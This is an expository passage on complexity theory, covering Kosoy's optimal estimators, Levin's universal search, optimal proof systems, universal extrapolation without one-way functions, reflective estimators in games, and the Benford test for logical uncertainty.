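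Kosoy restates HeurP in terms of squared error. A problem belongs to it exactly when it has a perfect estimator whose error is at most M/(a + 1), where a is the accuracy parameter. An optimal estimator's error may exceed each competitor's by at most this amount. This requirement is stronger than it sounds because the competitors may also take time polynomial in a. Once a reaches 2^k, a competitor can try every string of k bits, so the constant 1/2, which was optimal for a hard-core bit under negligible slack, is not optimal here. Tolerating polynomially small error does, however, produce an algorithm whose running time is optimal.

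### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Levin described universal search, an optimal algorithm for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all possible programs in parallel, gives each a fixed share of the time (smaller for longer programs), checks everything they print, and stops at the first correct solution. To factor 7614829, it would run programs until one printed 271 and 28099, then multiply them to check. If some program finds the factors in T steps and receives a millionth of the time, universal search needs about a million times T steps, plus the time for checking. The factor of a million depends on the program but not on the number, so universal search is at most polynomially slower than any other method on every number.

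This factor makes the algorithm useless in practice, because a thousand-bit program would receive roughly 2^(−1,000) of the time. Universal search also has a theoretical limit. It depends on the check and runs forever when no solution exists, so it gives no optimal algorithm for yes-or-no questions. Hirsch, Itsykson and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal heuristic algorithms for the image of an injective function*, noted that nobody knew of an optimal algorithm for any yes-or-no problem in NP outside P.

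### Algorithms that recognise tautologies

The best-studied case is tautologies, formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. One assignment of values that makes a formula false shows it is not a tautology, but nobody knows of a short, easily checked proof for every tautology. An optimal acceptor is an algorithm that accepts exactly the tautologies and, on each of them, is at most polynomially slower than any other correct algorithm. It may run forever on other formulas.

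Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a proof system broadly, as any fast procedure for checking proofs that accepts at least one proof of every tautology and none of any other formula. A system is p-optimal if, for each other system, some fast algorithm translates proofs from that system into it. Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák proved in 1989 that a p-optimal system exists if and only if an optimal acceptor does.

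One half of the argument uses universal search, which runs all programs and checks whether any of them prints a proof in a given p-optimal system. For any competing acceptor B, the record of B's run on a tautology is a proof in a system defined by B, and a polynomial-time translation turns it into a proof in the p-optimal system. One of the programs that universal search runs is the one that runs B and then translates the record, so the search is at most polynomially slower than B.

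In the other direction, the argument uses formulas stating that a proof system accepts no false formula of a given length. If the system is sound, these formulas are tautologies, and some correct acceptor recognises them quickly by their form. An optimal acceptor must then also accept them in polynomial time. A proof in the new, p-optimal system consists of a proof in any old system together with the acceptor's run on the statement that the old system is sound.

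Nobody has shown that an optimal acceptor exists, and many researchers suspect that none does. But a proof that none exists would prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could decide every formula and would be optimal. *Optimal Proof Systems for Complex Sets are Hard to Find* (2024) gives evidence that finding optimal proof systems outside the easy cases is inherently difficult.

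### How errors make an optimal acceptor possible

Universal search is hard to copy for tautologies because when a program answers "tautology", there is nothing to check. The answer may be wrong, and no efficient procedure can list all the programs that are always right. *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity* (Hirsch and Itsykson, 2009) showed that this obstacle disappears if the acceptor may accept a few false theorems.

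Their setting needs an efficient sampler that produces formulas which are not tautologies. It could, for example, choose values for the variables and then build a random formula that is false for those values. A randomized acceptor receives a formula x and a number d. It must accept every tautology. When the sampler draws a formula, the probability of drawing one that the acceptor accepts more than a quarter of the time must be less than 1/d. Their optimal acceptor works as follows:

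1. It runs the first m programs on x in parallel, where m grows extremely slowly with the length of x. Each program gets a stricter error parameter, d′ = 16m²d, and runs alongside an exhaustive search, so that no tautology goes unrecognised forever.
2. When a program accepts x after T steps, the acceptor draws many non-tautologies from the sampler and runs the program repeatedly on each of them, stopping every run after T steps.
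3. If the program accepts too many of these formulas, the acceptor ignores its verdict. Otherwise it accepts x and stops everything.

A correct competitor might fail the test by chance if its error rate were close to the limit. Hirsch and Itsykson therefore first show how to turn any correct program into one whose error rate is well below the limit. The new program runs many copies of the old one with the parameter 4d and accepts once 3/8 of them have accepted. Because the test runs a program for at most T steps, the acceptor can rely on a program that errs only on longer runs.

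The test works because the permitted error rate is an inverse polynomial. The acceptor needs on the order of d samples, up to smaller factors, to distinguish a program that errs on 1/d of the formulas from one that errs on 1/(4d). If the error had to be negligible, the acceptor would need more than polynomially many samples. If no errors were allowed, a single error among 2^n formulas would disqualify a program, and sampling would almost never find it. The test is impractical even at moderate error rates. With four programs and d = 100, the published constants require about 6 × 10¹⁶ trial runs to check one verdict.

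The acceptor U is optimal in the following sense. Write t(x, d) for an acceptor's median running time over its coin tosses. For every correct competitor W there are polynomials p and q such that, for every tautology x and every d,

$$t_U(x,d) \le \max_{d' \le q(d\cdot|x|)} p\big(t_W(x,d')\cdot|x|\cdot d\big),$$

where |x| is the length of x. So U is at most polynomially slower than W on each individual tautology, and not just on average. But the comparison lets U work at error rate 1/d while W may have to meet a stricter rate, up to a polynomial factor. U may also take exponential time. The theorem guarantees only that if any acceptor of this kind always runs in polynomial time, U does too.

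Kosoy restricts all algorithms to polynomial time and compares their errors, whereas Hirsch and Itsykson fix the permitted error and compare running times. Their theorem therefore doesn't produce an optimal estimator, but it does show that an optimal algorithm can exist because competitors' errors are large enough to detect by sampling.

Hirsch and colleagues later constructed an optimal algorithm that answers both yes and no, for a narrower problem. The problem is to decide whether a given string of n + 1 bits is an output of an easily computed one-to-one function on strings of n bits. The outputs make up exactly half of the longer strings. Testing a candidate program requires estimating its error rate on the other half, for which no sampler is available, but the rate can be worked out because the two halves are equally large. If a program says yes to a share b of all the longer strings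 and to a share a of the function's outputs, it says yes to a share 2b − a of the rest. For example, a program with b = 52% and a = 99% wrongly says yes to 5% of the strings that are not outputs. If certain cryptographic functions exist, no heuristic scheme solves this problem for some choices of the one-to-one function, so the optimal algorithm is slow for them, but still as fast as possible up to a polynomial.

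### Universal extrapolation

For prediction, polynomially small error seems to be a natural limit. Suppose an efficient program turns random bits into a sequence of symbols, and an observer who has seen the first few wants to predict the next. A good prediction is a random symbol whose distribution is close to the true distribution of the next symbol, given the symbols so far. If one-way functions do not exist, the observer can work backwards to random bits that would have produced those symbols, as the solver in Pessiland does, and run the program on them to generate the next one. An efficient algorithm can choose almost evenly among all such strings of bits, so the prediction is good.

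The observer need not know the program, because it can invert a universal machine instead of the source. A universal machine that runs random bits as its program imitates any source with an s-bit description at least about 2^(−s) of the time. As the sequence continues, programs that predict badly drop out, and the predictions can diverge from the source's by a total of only about s bits. In a long enough sequence, the predictions are therefore accurate at nearly every position. Impagliazzo and Levin announced this method in 1990 under the name universal extrapolation but gave no details. Hirahara and Nanashima worked it out in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023).

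The polynomially small error comes from the definition of a one-way function. If f is not one-way, some efficient algorithm inverts it with more than negligible probability, which may still be very low. Andrew Yao's amplification theorem raises this probability. Suppose every efficient algorithm failed to invert f on at least 1% of inputs. Then the probability of inverting f on 1,000 independent inputs at once would be only about 0.99^1,000, or 0.004%, and with more copies the combined function would be one-way. So if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can invert f on 99% of inputs, and by the same reasoning on all but any inverse-polynomial share. The reasoning doesn't extend to a negligible share, because smaller shares require more copies. If every efficient algorithm failed on only one input in 10³⁰, it would take about 10³⁰ copies to make the combined function hard,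 and with a negligible share no polynomial number is enough.

According to *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026), if one-way functions exist, there is no efficient universal learner, even if its error may stay at a fixed constant and it sees polynomially many observations. One-way functions can be used to generate bits that a short secret determines completely but that look like coin tosses to every efficient observer. A forecast of 1/2 for such a bit may still be optimal in Kosoy's sense, but it is far from the bit's true distribution given the past, which puts almost all the probability on one value.

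*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) draws the same dividing line in terms of compression. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given polynomial time. One-way functions exist, and universal extrapolation is infeasible, exactly when every efficient algorithm gets this length wrong on at least some inverse-polynomial share of random strings. One part of the proof uses a function that runs a random program of random length ℓ and outputs ℓ together with what the program prints. An algorithm looks for the complexity of a string z by trying to invert this function on z with each possible ℓ and reporting the smallest ℓ for which it succeeds. Strings of n bits have only about n possible values of ℓ, so an inverter whose failure rate is well below 1/n still succeeds with high probability for each value.

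### From extrapolation to learning

Hirahara and Nanashima proved that several kinds of learning are possible under exactly the same condition. In one of them, Alice and Bob share a secret and exchange messages, changing their behaviour as they go, while Eve sees only the messages and tries to imitate Bob's next one. Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum had shown in 2006 that Eve can succeed if one-way functions do not exist, but their Eve had to know the programs Alice and Bob were using, whereas Hirahara and Nanashima's does not.

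Their result on agnostic learning comes closest to the definition of an optimal estimator. The learner sees examples with labels and must find a rule h whose error rate satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(h) \le \min_{f}\,\mathrm{err}(f) + \varepsilon,$$

where the user chooses ε. The competitors f can include all functions, even those that no efficient algorithm computes, as long as an efficient process generates the examples and labels. Without one-way functions, limited computing power would therefore cost such a learner at most ε compared with unlimited computing power. This is a stronger guarantee than optimality among efficient algorithms, but it depends on an assumption that most cryptographers believe to be false.

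The guarantee also averages over the secrets. An inverter that fails on a share δ of the universal machine's outputs may fail on as much as 2^s·δ of the outputs that belong to one particular secret of s bits, so the bound is vacuous for long secrets. This problem does not arise if an efficient process chooses the secret at random, because a short program can then describe the choice and the messages together. Hirahara and Nanashima also give a version for individual cases, in which the running time grows exponentially with computational depth, a measure of how much harder a string is to produce quickly than with unlimited time. The probability that a process running in time t produces a string of depth greater than j is at most about t·2^(−j), apart from constants. Long running times are therefore correspondingly rare, as in Levin's definition of AvgP.

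There is a further restriction on input sizes. An ordinary one-way function resists inversion at all sufficiently large sizes, while an infinitely-often one-way function only has to resist it at infinitely many. Hirahara and Nanashima's main theorems assume that no infinitely-often one-way functions exist, and their learners then work at every sufficiently large size. Under the weaker assumption that no ordinary one-way functions exist, the learners may work at only infinitely many sizes, which could be very far apart, and the accuracy must be fixed in advance. Impagliazzo set this issue aside in 1995 but noted that it could move people back and forth between easy and hard worlds as their computers improved.

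Hirahara and Nanashima later removed the averaging over secrets in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2025), under the stronger assumption that an efficient algorithm can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity for every string. This is equivalent to having an errorless average-case algorithm for it. Their predictor then works for every efficient source, in time polynomial in the source's running time if the accuracy is at most polynomially fine. Universal extrapolation therefore works for typical secrets if an algorithm can compute this complexity on typical strings with occasional errors, and prediction works for all secrets if the algorithm can answer "don't know" instead of making those errors.

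They also constructed predictors that need no unproven assumption, one for each accuracy ε and each constant c that governs the running time. If efficient algorithms can predict a source's next bit to within every fixed accuracy, then for each ε, the predictor with a suitable c predicts it to within ε. The sources that can be predicted this well are exactly those whose output an efficient method can compress, block by block, almost down to its entropy. The theorem does not cover sources that efficient algorithms can predict only imperfectly, and it guarantees only constant accuracy, not an error that shrinks polynomially with the length of the sequence.

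## The case for slack that merely vanishes

Kosoy's general existence theorems require only that the slack vanish on average over computing budgets, with no fixed rate. Under this condition, every distributional estimation problem has an optimal estimator, provided that the estimator may use a little advice. The proof needs no assumption about one-way functions, and the theorem covers even problems that no program can solve. A related theorem removes the need for advice when a uniform, efficient program can generate questions together with their answers. But because the rate is not fixed, the slack may shrink so slowly that the guarantee means little at any computing budget available to a real reasoner.

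### Why the slack has to be averaged

Suppose a yes-or-no puzzle of size k takes 2^k steps to solve, and no shorter computation gives any hint of the answer. An estimator that runs for t steps at budget t should report 1/2 while t is below 2^k, and the true answer from then on. A competitor that runs for t² steps can report the true answer once t reaches 2^(k/2). At budgets between 2^(k/2) and 2^k, the estimator's mean squared error is therefore 1/4 and the competitor's is 0.

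The estimator could run for t² steps too, but then a competitor that runs for t⁴ steps could compute the answer once t reaches 2^(k/4). Whatever power of t the estimator uses, some competitor uses a higher one and beats it by 1/4 over a range of budgets. This range exists for every k and moves upwards as k grows. So no estimator for this puzzle has slack that tends to zero as k and t grow together.

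The range is short, though, if we count budgets in squarings. For k = 1,000 it runs from 2^500 to 2^1,000, which is a single squaring, and the same is true for every other k. The estimator falls behind the competitor for one squaring and matches it during all the others, so its average disadvantage on this scale tends to zero as the average includes more budgets. We can measure the scale with log log t, because squaring t doubles log t and so adds 1 to log log t. Raising t to the power c adds log c.

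Averaging would be unnecessary if there were a single distribution over questions instead of one for each size. The lowest error achievable at budget t would then never increase and never go below zero as t grows, so it would converge, and the gain from squaring the budget would tend to zero as the budget grows. With one distribution per size, each size has its own sequence of errors, and the sudden drop can come at a larger budget for each successive size.

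### The sum over budgets

The averaged tolerance went through several versions in 2015 and 2016. At first the theory had no budget parameter. Estimators were families of polynomial-size circuits, and the slack had to be negligible or tend to zero. The next version added a parameter t for circuit size. For every problem, the best circuit of size at most t proved to be optimal in an averaged sense, meaning that its average slack tended to zero as k grew. The average ran, on the log log scale, over all budgets up to a bound that grew faster than every quasi-polynomial function. Quasi-polynomial functions have the form 2^((log k)^m) for a fixed m and lie between the polynomials and the exponentials.

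Later versions replaced the circuits with randomized programs that take a logarithmic amount of advice, and they also demanded a rate. Let φ(k) be a function that tends to infinity, perhaps very slowly, and let the average run up to the budget

$$T(k) = 2^{(\log k)^{\varphi(k)}}.$$

The average slack then had to shrink like some power of 1/φ(k), and in another version like 1/φ(k) itself. The same existence theorems held in each case.

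In the published theory, Kosoy replaces these averages with the weighted sum that defines the averaged tolerance, the fall space $\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{uni}}$. The sum of ε(k,t)/(t log t) over all budgets t must be at most M log log p(k). The weight 1/(t log t) is nearly proportional to the growth of log log t between t and t + 1, so for large T, the budgets between T and T² have a total weight of about (ln 2)², or 0.48, whatever T is. This condition implies the older one. The budgets up to T(k) have a total weight of about 0.48·φ(k)·log log k, and their weighted slack adds up to at most M log log p(k), so their average slack is at most a constant times 1/φ(k).

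A slack of 1/log log t narrowly fails to qualify because it tends to zero too slowly. Its weighted sum grows by only about 6.6 over the first million squarings. A slack of 1/(log log t)² falls just fast enough to qualify.

The budgets at which the slack stays large need not be as rare as 4, 16, 256 and so on. If the slack is 1, the largest possible for a yes-or-no question, whenever t is a power of two and 0 otherwise, the sum is

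$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^j\,j} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

Even a slack of 1 at every prime budget gives a finite sum, about 1.13. An estimator could therefore count as optimal even if it were useless at every budget of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. The estimators Kosoy constructs don't behave like this, but the definition allows it.

The bound of M log log p(k) also allows more slack as k grows. A slack of 1 at every budget up to k⁵ is acceptable, because log log k⁵ is only log 5 more than log log k. The condition therefore places no constraint on an estimator at budgets below any fixed polynomial in k. Yet it excludes a slack of 2^(−k) that stays the same at all budgets, because the total weight is infinite and any positive constant slack gives an infinite sum. For errors that more computation cannot remove, Kosoy defines a variant that ends the sum at a maximum budget. If this maximum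 is 2^(2^k), a constant slack of about (log log k)/k is small enough.

### An optimal estimator for every problem

Kosoy describes the construction behind the general theorem as "rather trivial". For each k and t, the advice string is the program of at most log t bits that, when run for t steps, has the lowest mean squared error on questions of size k. The estimator runs this program on the question and reports its output.

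Call the error of this estimator e(k, t). It never rises with t, because a larger budget only adds candidates. (A program that runs out of time may by luck do better at t than at t + 1. The full proof therefore assumes only that e is no higher at budgets beyond some polynomial in k and t than it is at t.)

Now take a competitor that spends t² steps. At budget t² the competitor's program is itself one of the candidates, so e(k, t²) is no higher than the competitor's error at budget t. The estimator's slack at t is therefore at most e(k, t) − e(k, t²), which is what it would gain by squaring its own budget. Starting from a budget of 2 and squaring again and again, we can add up these gains:

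$$[e(k,2)-e(k,4)] + [e(k,4)-e(k,16)] + [e(k,16)-e(k,256)] + \dots \;\le\; e(k,2) \;\le\; \tfrac14.$$

All terms between the first and the last cancel. The bound of 1/4 holds for yes-or-no questions because the constant 1/2 achieves that error, if we count this constant among the shortest programs. The gains may come in any order and at any budget, but their total cannot exceed the initial error.

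The same cancellation works for the sequence 3, 9, 81 and so on, and for any other starting point. To cover all budgets together, write t_u for 2^(2^u), so that adding 1 to u squares the budget. Then

$$\int_0^{\infty}\big[e(k,t_u)-e(k,t_{u+1})\big]\,du \;\le\; \int_0^1 e(k,t_u)\,du \;\le\; \tfrac14.$$

A competitor's running time may also grow with k. Suppose it is k^n·t^m. For t ≥ 2 this is at most t^(m + n log k), so the competitor is ahead by log(m + n log k) squarings instead of one, and the total gain is at most a quarter of that number. Since

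$$\log(m+n\log k) = \log\log\big(2^m k^n\big),$$

the bound is the double logarithm of a polynomial in k, just as the definition of the tolerance allows.

The advice may be longer than log t bits, in which case the theorem compares the estimator with competitors that may also use longer advice. But the permitted length must grow steadily enough that some polynomial increase in the budget always doubles it. Log t meets this condition because squaring t doubles log t. A competitor with 3 log t bits of advice therefore fits among the candidates at a budget of t⁴, once t is large enough to leave room for the competitor's code. A fixed length, including zero, does not meet the condition, so the theorem gives no uniform estimators.

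For some problems, such as deciding whether a program halts, no algorithm can find the required advice. Kosoy still regards estimators that need such advice as "semi-realistic", because they answer quickly once they have it.

### How much computation the guarantee needs

The total gain of 1/4 limits the average gain over n squarings to 1/(4n). This is sure to be as low as 0.01 only after 25 squarings. Starting from 2, they lead to a budget of

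$$2^{2^{25}} = 2^{33{,}554{,}432},$$

a number with about ten million digits. Six squarings lead to 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, which large computers can manage, and there the bound on the average gain is 0.042. After eight squarings the budget is about 10⁷⁷ steps, far beyond any computer, and the bound is still 0.031.

These figures leave out the dependence on k. If k = 1,000 and the competitor takes k³t² steps, it is ahead by log(2 + 3 log 1,000), or almost 5 squarings. The total gain may then be as high as 5/4, and it takes 125 squarings to bring the bound on the average down to 0.01. The budget is then 2^(2^125), which has more than 10³⁷ digits.

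These are worst-case bounds, and many problems reach their lowest error much sooner. Against the competitor that only squares t, at most 25 squarings from a given starting point can bring a gain of 0.01 or more, no matter how many times t is squared. But a reasoner who knows nothing else about a problem cannot tell how many such squarings remain. In the 2^k-step puzzle with k = 1,000, for example, the first nine squarings gain nothing and the tenth removes the whole error.

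In defence of the theorem, the competitor in this calculation has far more time than the estimator, with 10²⁴ steps when the estimator has 10¹². Against programs of at most log t bits that also run for t steps, the constructed estimator has no slack at any size or budget, because it is by definition the best of them. The slack only covers the rivals' polynomial advantage. However, the exact guarantee against equally limited programs comes from the estimator's construction, not from the tolerance. Another estimator could satisfy the sum over budgets and still lose to a program of the same length and speed at every power of two.

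With logarithmic advice, the exact guarantee also covers only programs that are short relative to the budget. A budget of 2^64 admits programs of up to 64 bits, the length of eight typed characters, and a 1,000-bit program enters the comparison only at a budget of 2^1,000. Longer advice removes this restriction, but then somebody has to supply a longer string.

### Finding the best program from samples

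For many problems, an estimator can find a good program by itself. Kosoy calls a problem samplable if an efficient program, the sampler, can generate question-answer pairs. The questions must at least approximately follow the problem's distribution. Individual answers may be wrong, but the answers to a typical question must average roughly the true value.

The hidden bit from the discussion of one-way functions is an example. Predicting x·r from f(x) and r may be infeasible, but anyone can choose x and r at random, compute f(x), and record the question (f(x), r) with its correct answer, x·r. In an example with noisy answers, the question is a random logical formula, and the quantity to estimate is the share of assignments that make it true. The sampler picks one random assignment and answers 1 if it makes the formula true and 0 if not, so the expected answer equals that share.

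Kosoy compares samplable problems, very roughly, to the class NP ∩ coNP, where every yes or no answer has a short, easily checked proof. If a sampler makes no errors, the coin tosses that led it to a question and its answer can serve as a proof of that answer, because anyone can rerun the sampler on the same tosses and check.

Let l be log t rounded down (strictly, the logarithm of t + 2). For a yes-or-no problem, the estimator works as follows:

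1. It draws 2l² questions with answers from the sampler.
2. It runs every program of at most l bits on all of these questions, for t steps each.
3. For each program, it computes the average squared difference between the program's outputs and the sampler's answers.
4. It picks the program with the smallest average and runs it for t steps on the question it has to answer.

With a budget of one million, l is 19. The estimator draws 722 questions and tries 1,048,575 programs, for about 757 million runs of up to a million steps each. The total number of steps grows roughly like t² log² t, so it is polynomial. Like Levin's universal search, the method tries all short programs, but it relies on their performance on past questions and so doesn't need a way to check the final answer. Hirsch and Itsykson's acceptor similarly tests programs on formulas whose status is already known.

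Noisy answers do not spoil the comparison. If a is the sampler's answer to x, and h(x) is a program's output, then apart from the sampler's own errors

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)-a)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)-f(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-a)^2\big].$$

The last term is the noise in the answers. It raises every program's average by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of the averages.

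The estimator could still choose badly if a poor program happened to do well on the sample. In Kosoy's proof, the chance that a given program's average is off by more than 1/√l is at most e^(−l). There are fewer than 2^(l+1) programs, so the chance that any of their averages is off by this much is below 2(2/e)^l, which tends to zero as l grows. For l = 19, this bound is about 0.6%.

The permitted deviation of 1/√l is much larger, at 0.23 for l = 19. It can make the best program look worse than it is and a poor one look better, so it adds as much as 2/√l, or 0.46, to the slack. With a million steps, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing on yes-or-no questions, where always answering 1/2 gives an error of only 0.25. Reducing this part of the slack to 0.01 takes a budget of about 2^40,000. That is far smaller than 2^(2^25), so in the long run the gains from squaring the budget limit the guarantee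 more than the sampling does.

The estimator needs no advice beyond what the sampler uses. If the sampler is uniform, the estimator is too, but it is still optimal even among estimators that receive a logarithmic amount of advice.

| Problems covered | Advice the estimator uses | Advice its competitors may use |
|---|---|---|
| All | The best short program for each size and budget | Strings of comparable length, for example logarithmic |
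| Samplable | Only the sampler's own advice, if any | Logarithmic |

There are two further conditions. The sampler's errors must meet a stricter version of the tolerance, in which the largest error at any budget from t onwards takes the place of the error at t. A sampler that failed at every power of two would not qualify. The estimator also needs enough coin tosses to draw its sample and run randomized programs on it. A polynomial number is enough. (Kosoy's overview says that a logarithmic number will do, but the theorem's own condition excludes it: the permitted number must be able to absorb an extra factor of log t after a polynomial increase in the budget, and log t itself cannot.)

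Under negligible slack, the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimate of the hidden bit only if f is one-way, which nobody has proved for any function. The theorem shows that, under vanishing slack, the sampling estimator is optimal whether or not f is one-way. If no efficient program can predict the bit, the estimator does about as well as the constant 1/2 at most budgets too small for an exhaustive search. If some short program can predict the bit, the estimator finds it once the budget is large enough, even if nobody knows that f is broken. But this guarantee holds only on average and at enormous budgets, whereas the result that assumes f is one-way limits a competitor's advantage to a negligible amount at every large size.

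The method also gives a form of universal prediction. The sampler draws a random program and a time limit, runs the program, and uses the first k bits of output as the question and the next bit as the answer. Many programs output the same first k bits but differ on the next one, so the answers are noisy, and the estimator estimates the probability of the next bit. Universal extrapolation solves a similar task if one-way functions do not exist. The sampling estimator does not need this condition, because it only has to perform as well as efficient predictors, and its estimates may remain far from the true probabilities.

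In an early version of this construction, the probability of drawing a time limit above n was about log log k / log log n. For k = 1,000, one draw in three would exceed 2^1,000 steps. A sampler with budget t must leave out programs whose limits exceed t, so its error falls only like 1/log log t. This error was small enough for the earlier averaged tolerance but is too large for the later sum over budgets. A distribution with slightly fewer extreme time limits would satisfy the newer condition too.

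### Quasi-polynomial time counts as certainty

Under an allowance of M log log p(k), a problem can count as having no uncertainty even when the algorithm that solves it takes more than polynomial time. Suppose an algorithm solves a problem in k^(log k) = 2^((log k)²) steps, which is quasi-polynomial. This is about 8 × 10²⁹ steps at k = 1,000 and about 10¹²⁰ at k = 1,000,000. Let an estimator report 1/2 when its budget is smaller than this and the correct answer otherwise. Its error is 1/4 for the first 2 log log k squarings of the budget and zero after that, so the weighted sum of its errors is at most a constant times log log k. This is within the tolerance, so the estimator counts as perfect.

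Kosoy proves this in general. If an estimator's error is within the tolerance once the budget t is replaced with any budget above

$$2^{(\log p(k)\,\log t)^m},$$

where p is a polynomial and m is fixed, then its error is within the tolerance at the original budgets as well. The replacement turns log log t into m(log log p(k) + log log t). On the log log scale it therefore stretches everything by a factor of m and shifts it by m log log p(k). The stretch multiplies the sum by a constant, and the shift adds a term of exactly the kind that the definition permits.

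For instance, László Babai's algorithm for graph isomorphism decides in quasi-polynomial time whether two networks are the same apart from the labels of their nodes. Under this tolerance, the answer to every such question is certain, whatever the distribution. The number field sieve, a standard method for factoring large numbers, takes longer than quasi-polynomial time, so it does not make a number's factors certain.

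Kosoy presents the result as a way to understand an obscure definition. On this reading, an estimate under $\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{uni}}$ expresses the uncertainty that remains for a reasoner who can run any quasi-polynomial computation. That is a coherent idealisation, as is polynomial time. But the theory was meant to describe what a reasoner should believe before it can run the full computation, and for these problems the tolerance does not constrain beliefs at that stage. The estimator above outputs 1/2 at small budgets, which seems sensible. But an estimator that gave the wrong answer with complete confidence at all those budgets, and the right one afterwards, would also count as perfect, because its weighted sum is only four times as large.

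Quasi-polynomial certainty is a weakness of the present definition, but the existence theorem probably doesn't require it. The present definition needs the allowance because a competitor may take k⁵ steps even at a budget of 4, when the estimator has almost no time. Suppose instead that the estimator always received k·t steps and that the sum measured budgets by log log(kt). A competitor could then take at most (kt)^m steps for some fixed m, and the total gain would be at most a quarter of log m, which does not depend on k. A slack of 1 up to t = k⁵ would still be acceptable, but a slack of 1 up to k^(log k) would last for about log log k squarings and break the bound. Such a definition would separate polynomial from quasi-polynomial time, but it might depend more on the details of the model of computation, and the theory's other theorems would need checking against it.

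### Estimators that predict one another

So far the function f has been fixed in advance, but when several reasoners try to predict one another, the quantity each must estimate depends on the estimators. In a game, for example, each player wants to predict how the others will act, and their actions depend on what they expect that player to do. Kosoy mentions that optimal estimators also exist for such reflective systems. The published paper omits the proofs, but the work from 2015 and 2016 gives them for the earlier averaged tolerance.

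The difficulty appears when an estimator has to report the probability that its own report will be below 1/2. Suppose reports are multiples of 0.01. A report of 0.49 is below 1/2, so the correct value is 1, while a report of 0.50 is not, so the correct value is 0. Every fixed report is wrong by at least 1/2.

The solution is to draw the advice string at random. Suppose the string leads to a report of 0.49 with probability 0.495 and a report of 0.50 otherwise. The probability of a report below 1/2 is then 0.495, so each report is wrong by only 0.005, and neither can be improved.

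The general proof follows the same idea. For every size and budget, it assigns each estimator a probability distribution over a finite list of programs. Together, these distributions determine the functions to be estimated, and therefore the best programs for estimating them. By the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem, some choice of distributions uses only the best programs for the functions it determines. The argument requires each function to depend continuously on the estimators, so that all but finitely many of their programs have almost no effect on it. The systems can otherwise be arbitrary.

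A corollary covers games with a fixed number of players and actions, whose payoffs depend on a question of size k and may be hard to compute. Each player estimates the payoff of each of its actions, given how the others choose, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The budget for these estimates is drawn at random, evenly on the log log scale, from the budgets up to T(k). The result is an approximate Nash equilibrium for players with limited computation, in which no player can gain more than a vanishing amount by switching alone to another efficient strategy. Reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the device, play a similar role for players with unlimited computation.

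The alternative strategies have a lower time limit, with φ(k)^(1−δ) in place of φ(k) for some small positive δ. Otherwise, a player who draws a small budget could lose to an alternative that always uses a large one. With the lower limit, only a fraction 1/φ(k)^δ of the draws falls below what the alternative can use. If φ(k) = 100 and δ = 1/2, that fraction is 10%, but at k = 1,000, T(k) would then be 2 raised to a power of about 10¹⁰⁰.

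Players can do without random advice if their choices change gradually with their payoff estimates. Suppose a player takes each action with probability proportional to 2^(u/τ), where u is the estimated payoff and τ is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the player favours better actions. A small change in the estimates then changes the player's behaviour only slightly, whereas a player who always takes the action with the highest estimate can switch abruptly when two estimates are nearly equal. If every player's temperature falls slowly enough as k grows, ordinary advice strings are enough. The players then reach an approximate equilibrium in which each one's score is its expected payoff plus τ times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of its choice.

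## Logical uncertainty and convergence without a rate

Kosoy's optimal estimators answer families of questions, and their errors are averages over a family. Research on logical uncertainty instead looks for a program that gives a probability to each individual statement in a formal language, such as "7614829 is prime", before it has had time to work out whether the statement is true. These statements don't come from a distribution, so there is no average error to compare. Researchers usually take a sequence of similar statements and set a requirement on how the probabilities behave as the sequence goes on. Most of these requirements concern only the limit, so the error must shrink to zero, but at no particular rate.

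### The Benford test

The number 3↑ⁿ3 is 27 for n = 1 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987 for n = 2. For n = 3 it is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, and nobody is likely ever to learn its first digit. But all these numbers are powers of 3, and about 30.1% of the powers of 3 begin with a 1 (the exact share is log₁₀ 2), as Benford's law predicts. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) set the minimum requirement that a program that assigns probabilities quickly should give the sentence "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" a probability that tends to log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

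A program could pass by having that number built in, so the general version of the test covers every sequence of sentences that looks like tosses of a biased coin to fast programs. Let W be a fast program that picks out some of the sentences, let k(W) be its length in bits, and let r(m, W) be the share of true sentences among the first m that it picks. The sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability p if some constant c satisfies

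$$|r(m,W)-p| < \frac{c\,k(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

for every W and every m ≥ 3 (with natural logarithms). The sentences must also be provable or disprovable, and a fast program must be able to recognise which sentences belong to the sequence.

If c = 1 and W is 20 bits long, the permitted deviation is about 0.30 for 10,000 sentences, 0.032 for a million and 0.0034 for a hundred million. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the observed frequency of heads in real coin tosses strays from p by about √(log log m)/√m again and again, so a bound that shrank any faster would exclude real coins. The factor k(W) is needed because, among many programs, some will pick out an unusual selection by luck. With these allowances, the tosses of a real coin form an irreducible pattern with probability 1. The claim that the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 also form one is a conjecture.

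Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that passes the general test. To judge sentence number N, it tries the probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each candidate P it looks for a simple class X of sentences that contains the one in question. It then checks P against every other simple class Y that also contains the sentence, using the score

$$\max\left(K(X),\ \frac{|F-P|\sqrt{Q}}{K(Y)\sqrt{\log\log Q}}\right).$$

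Here K is the length of the program that defines a class, Q is the number of sentences in both classes that the algorithm can already settle, and F is the share of those that are true. A high score means the class X is complicated or the frequency in Y contradicts P. For each P, the algorithm finds the lowest score that any X gives for each Y, then takes the highest of these scores. It outputs the P for which this result is lowest. This takes up to about N⁴ program runs, or 10¹² for sentence number 1,000.

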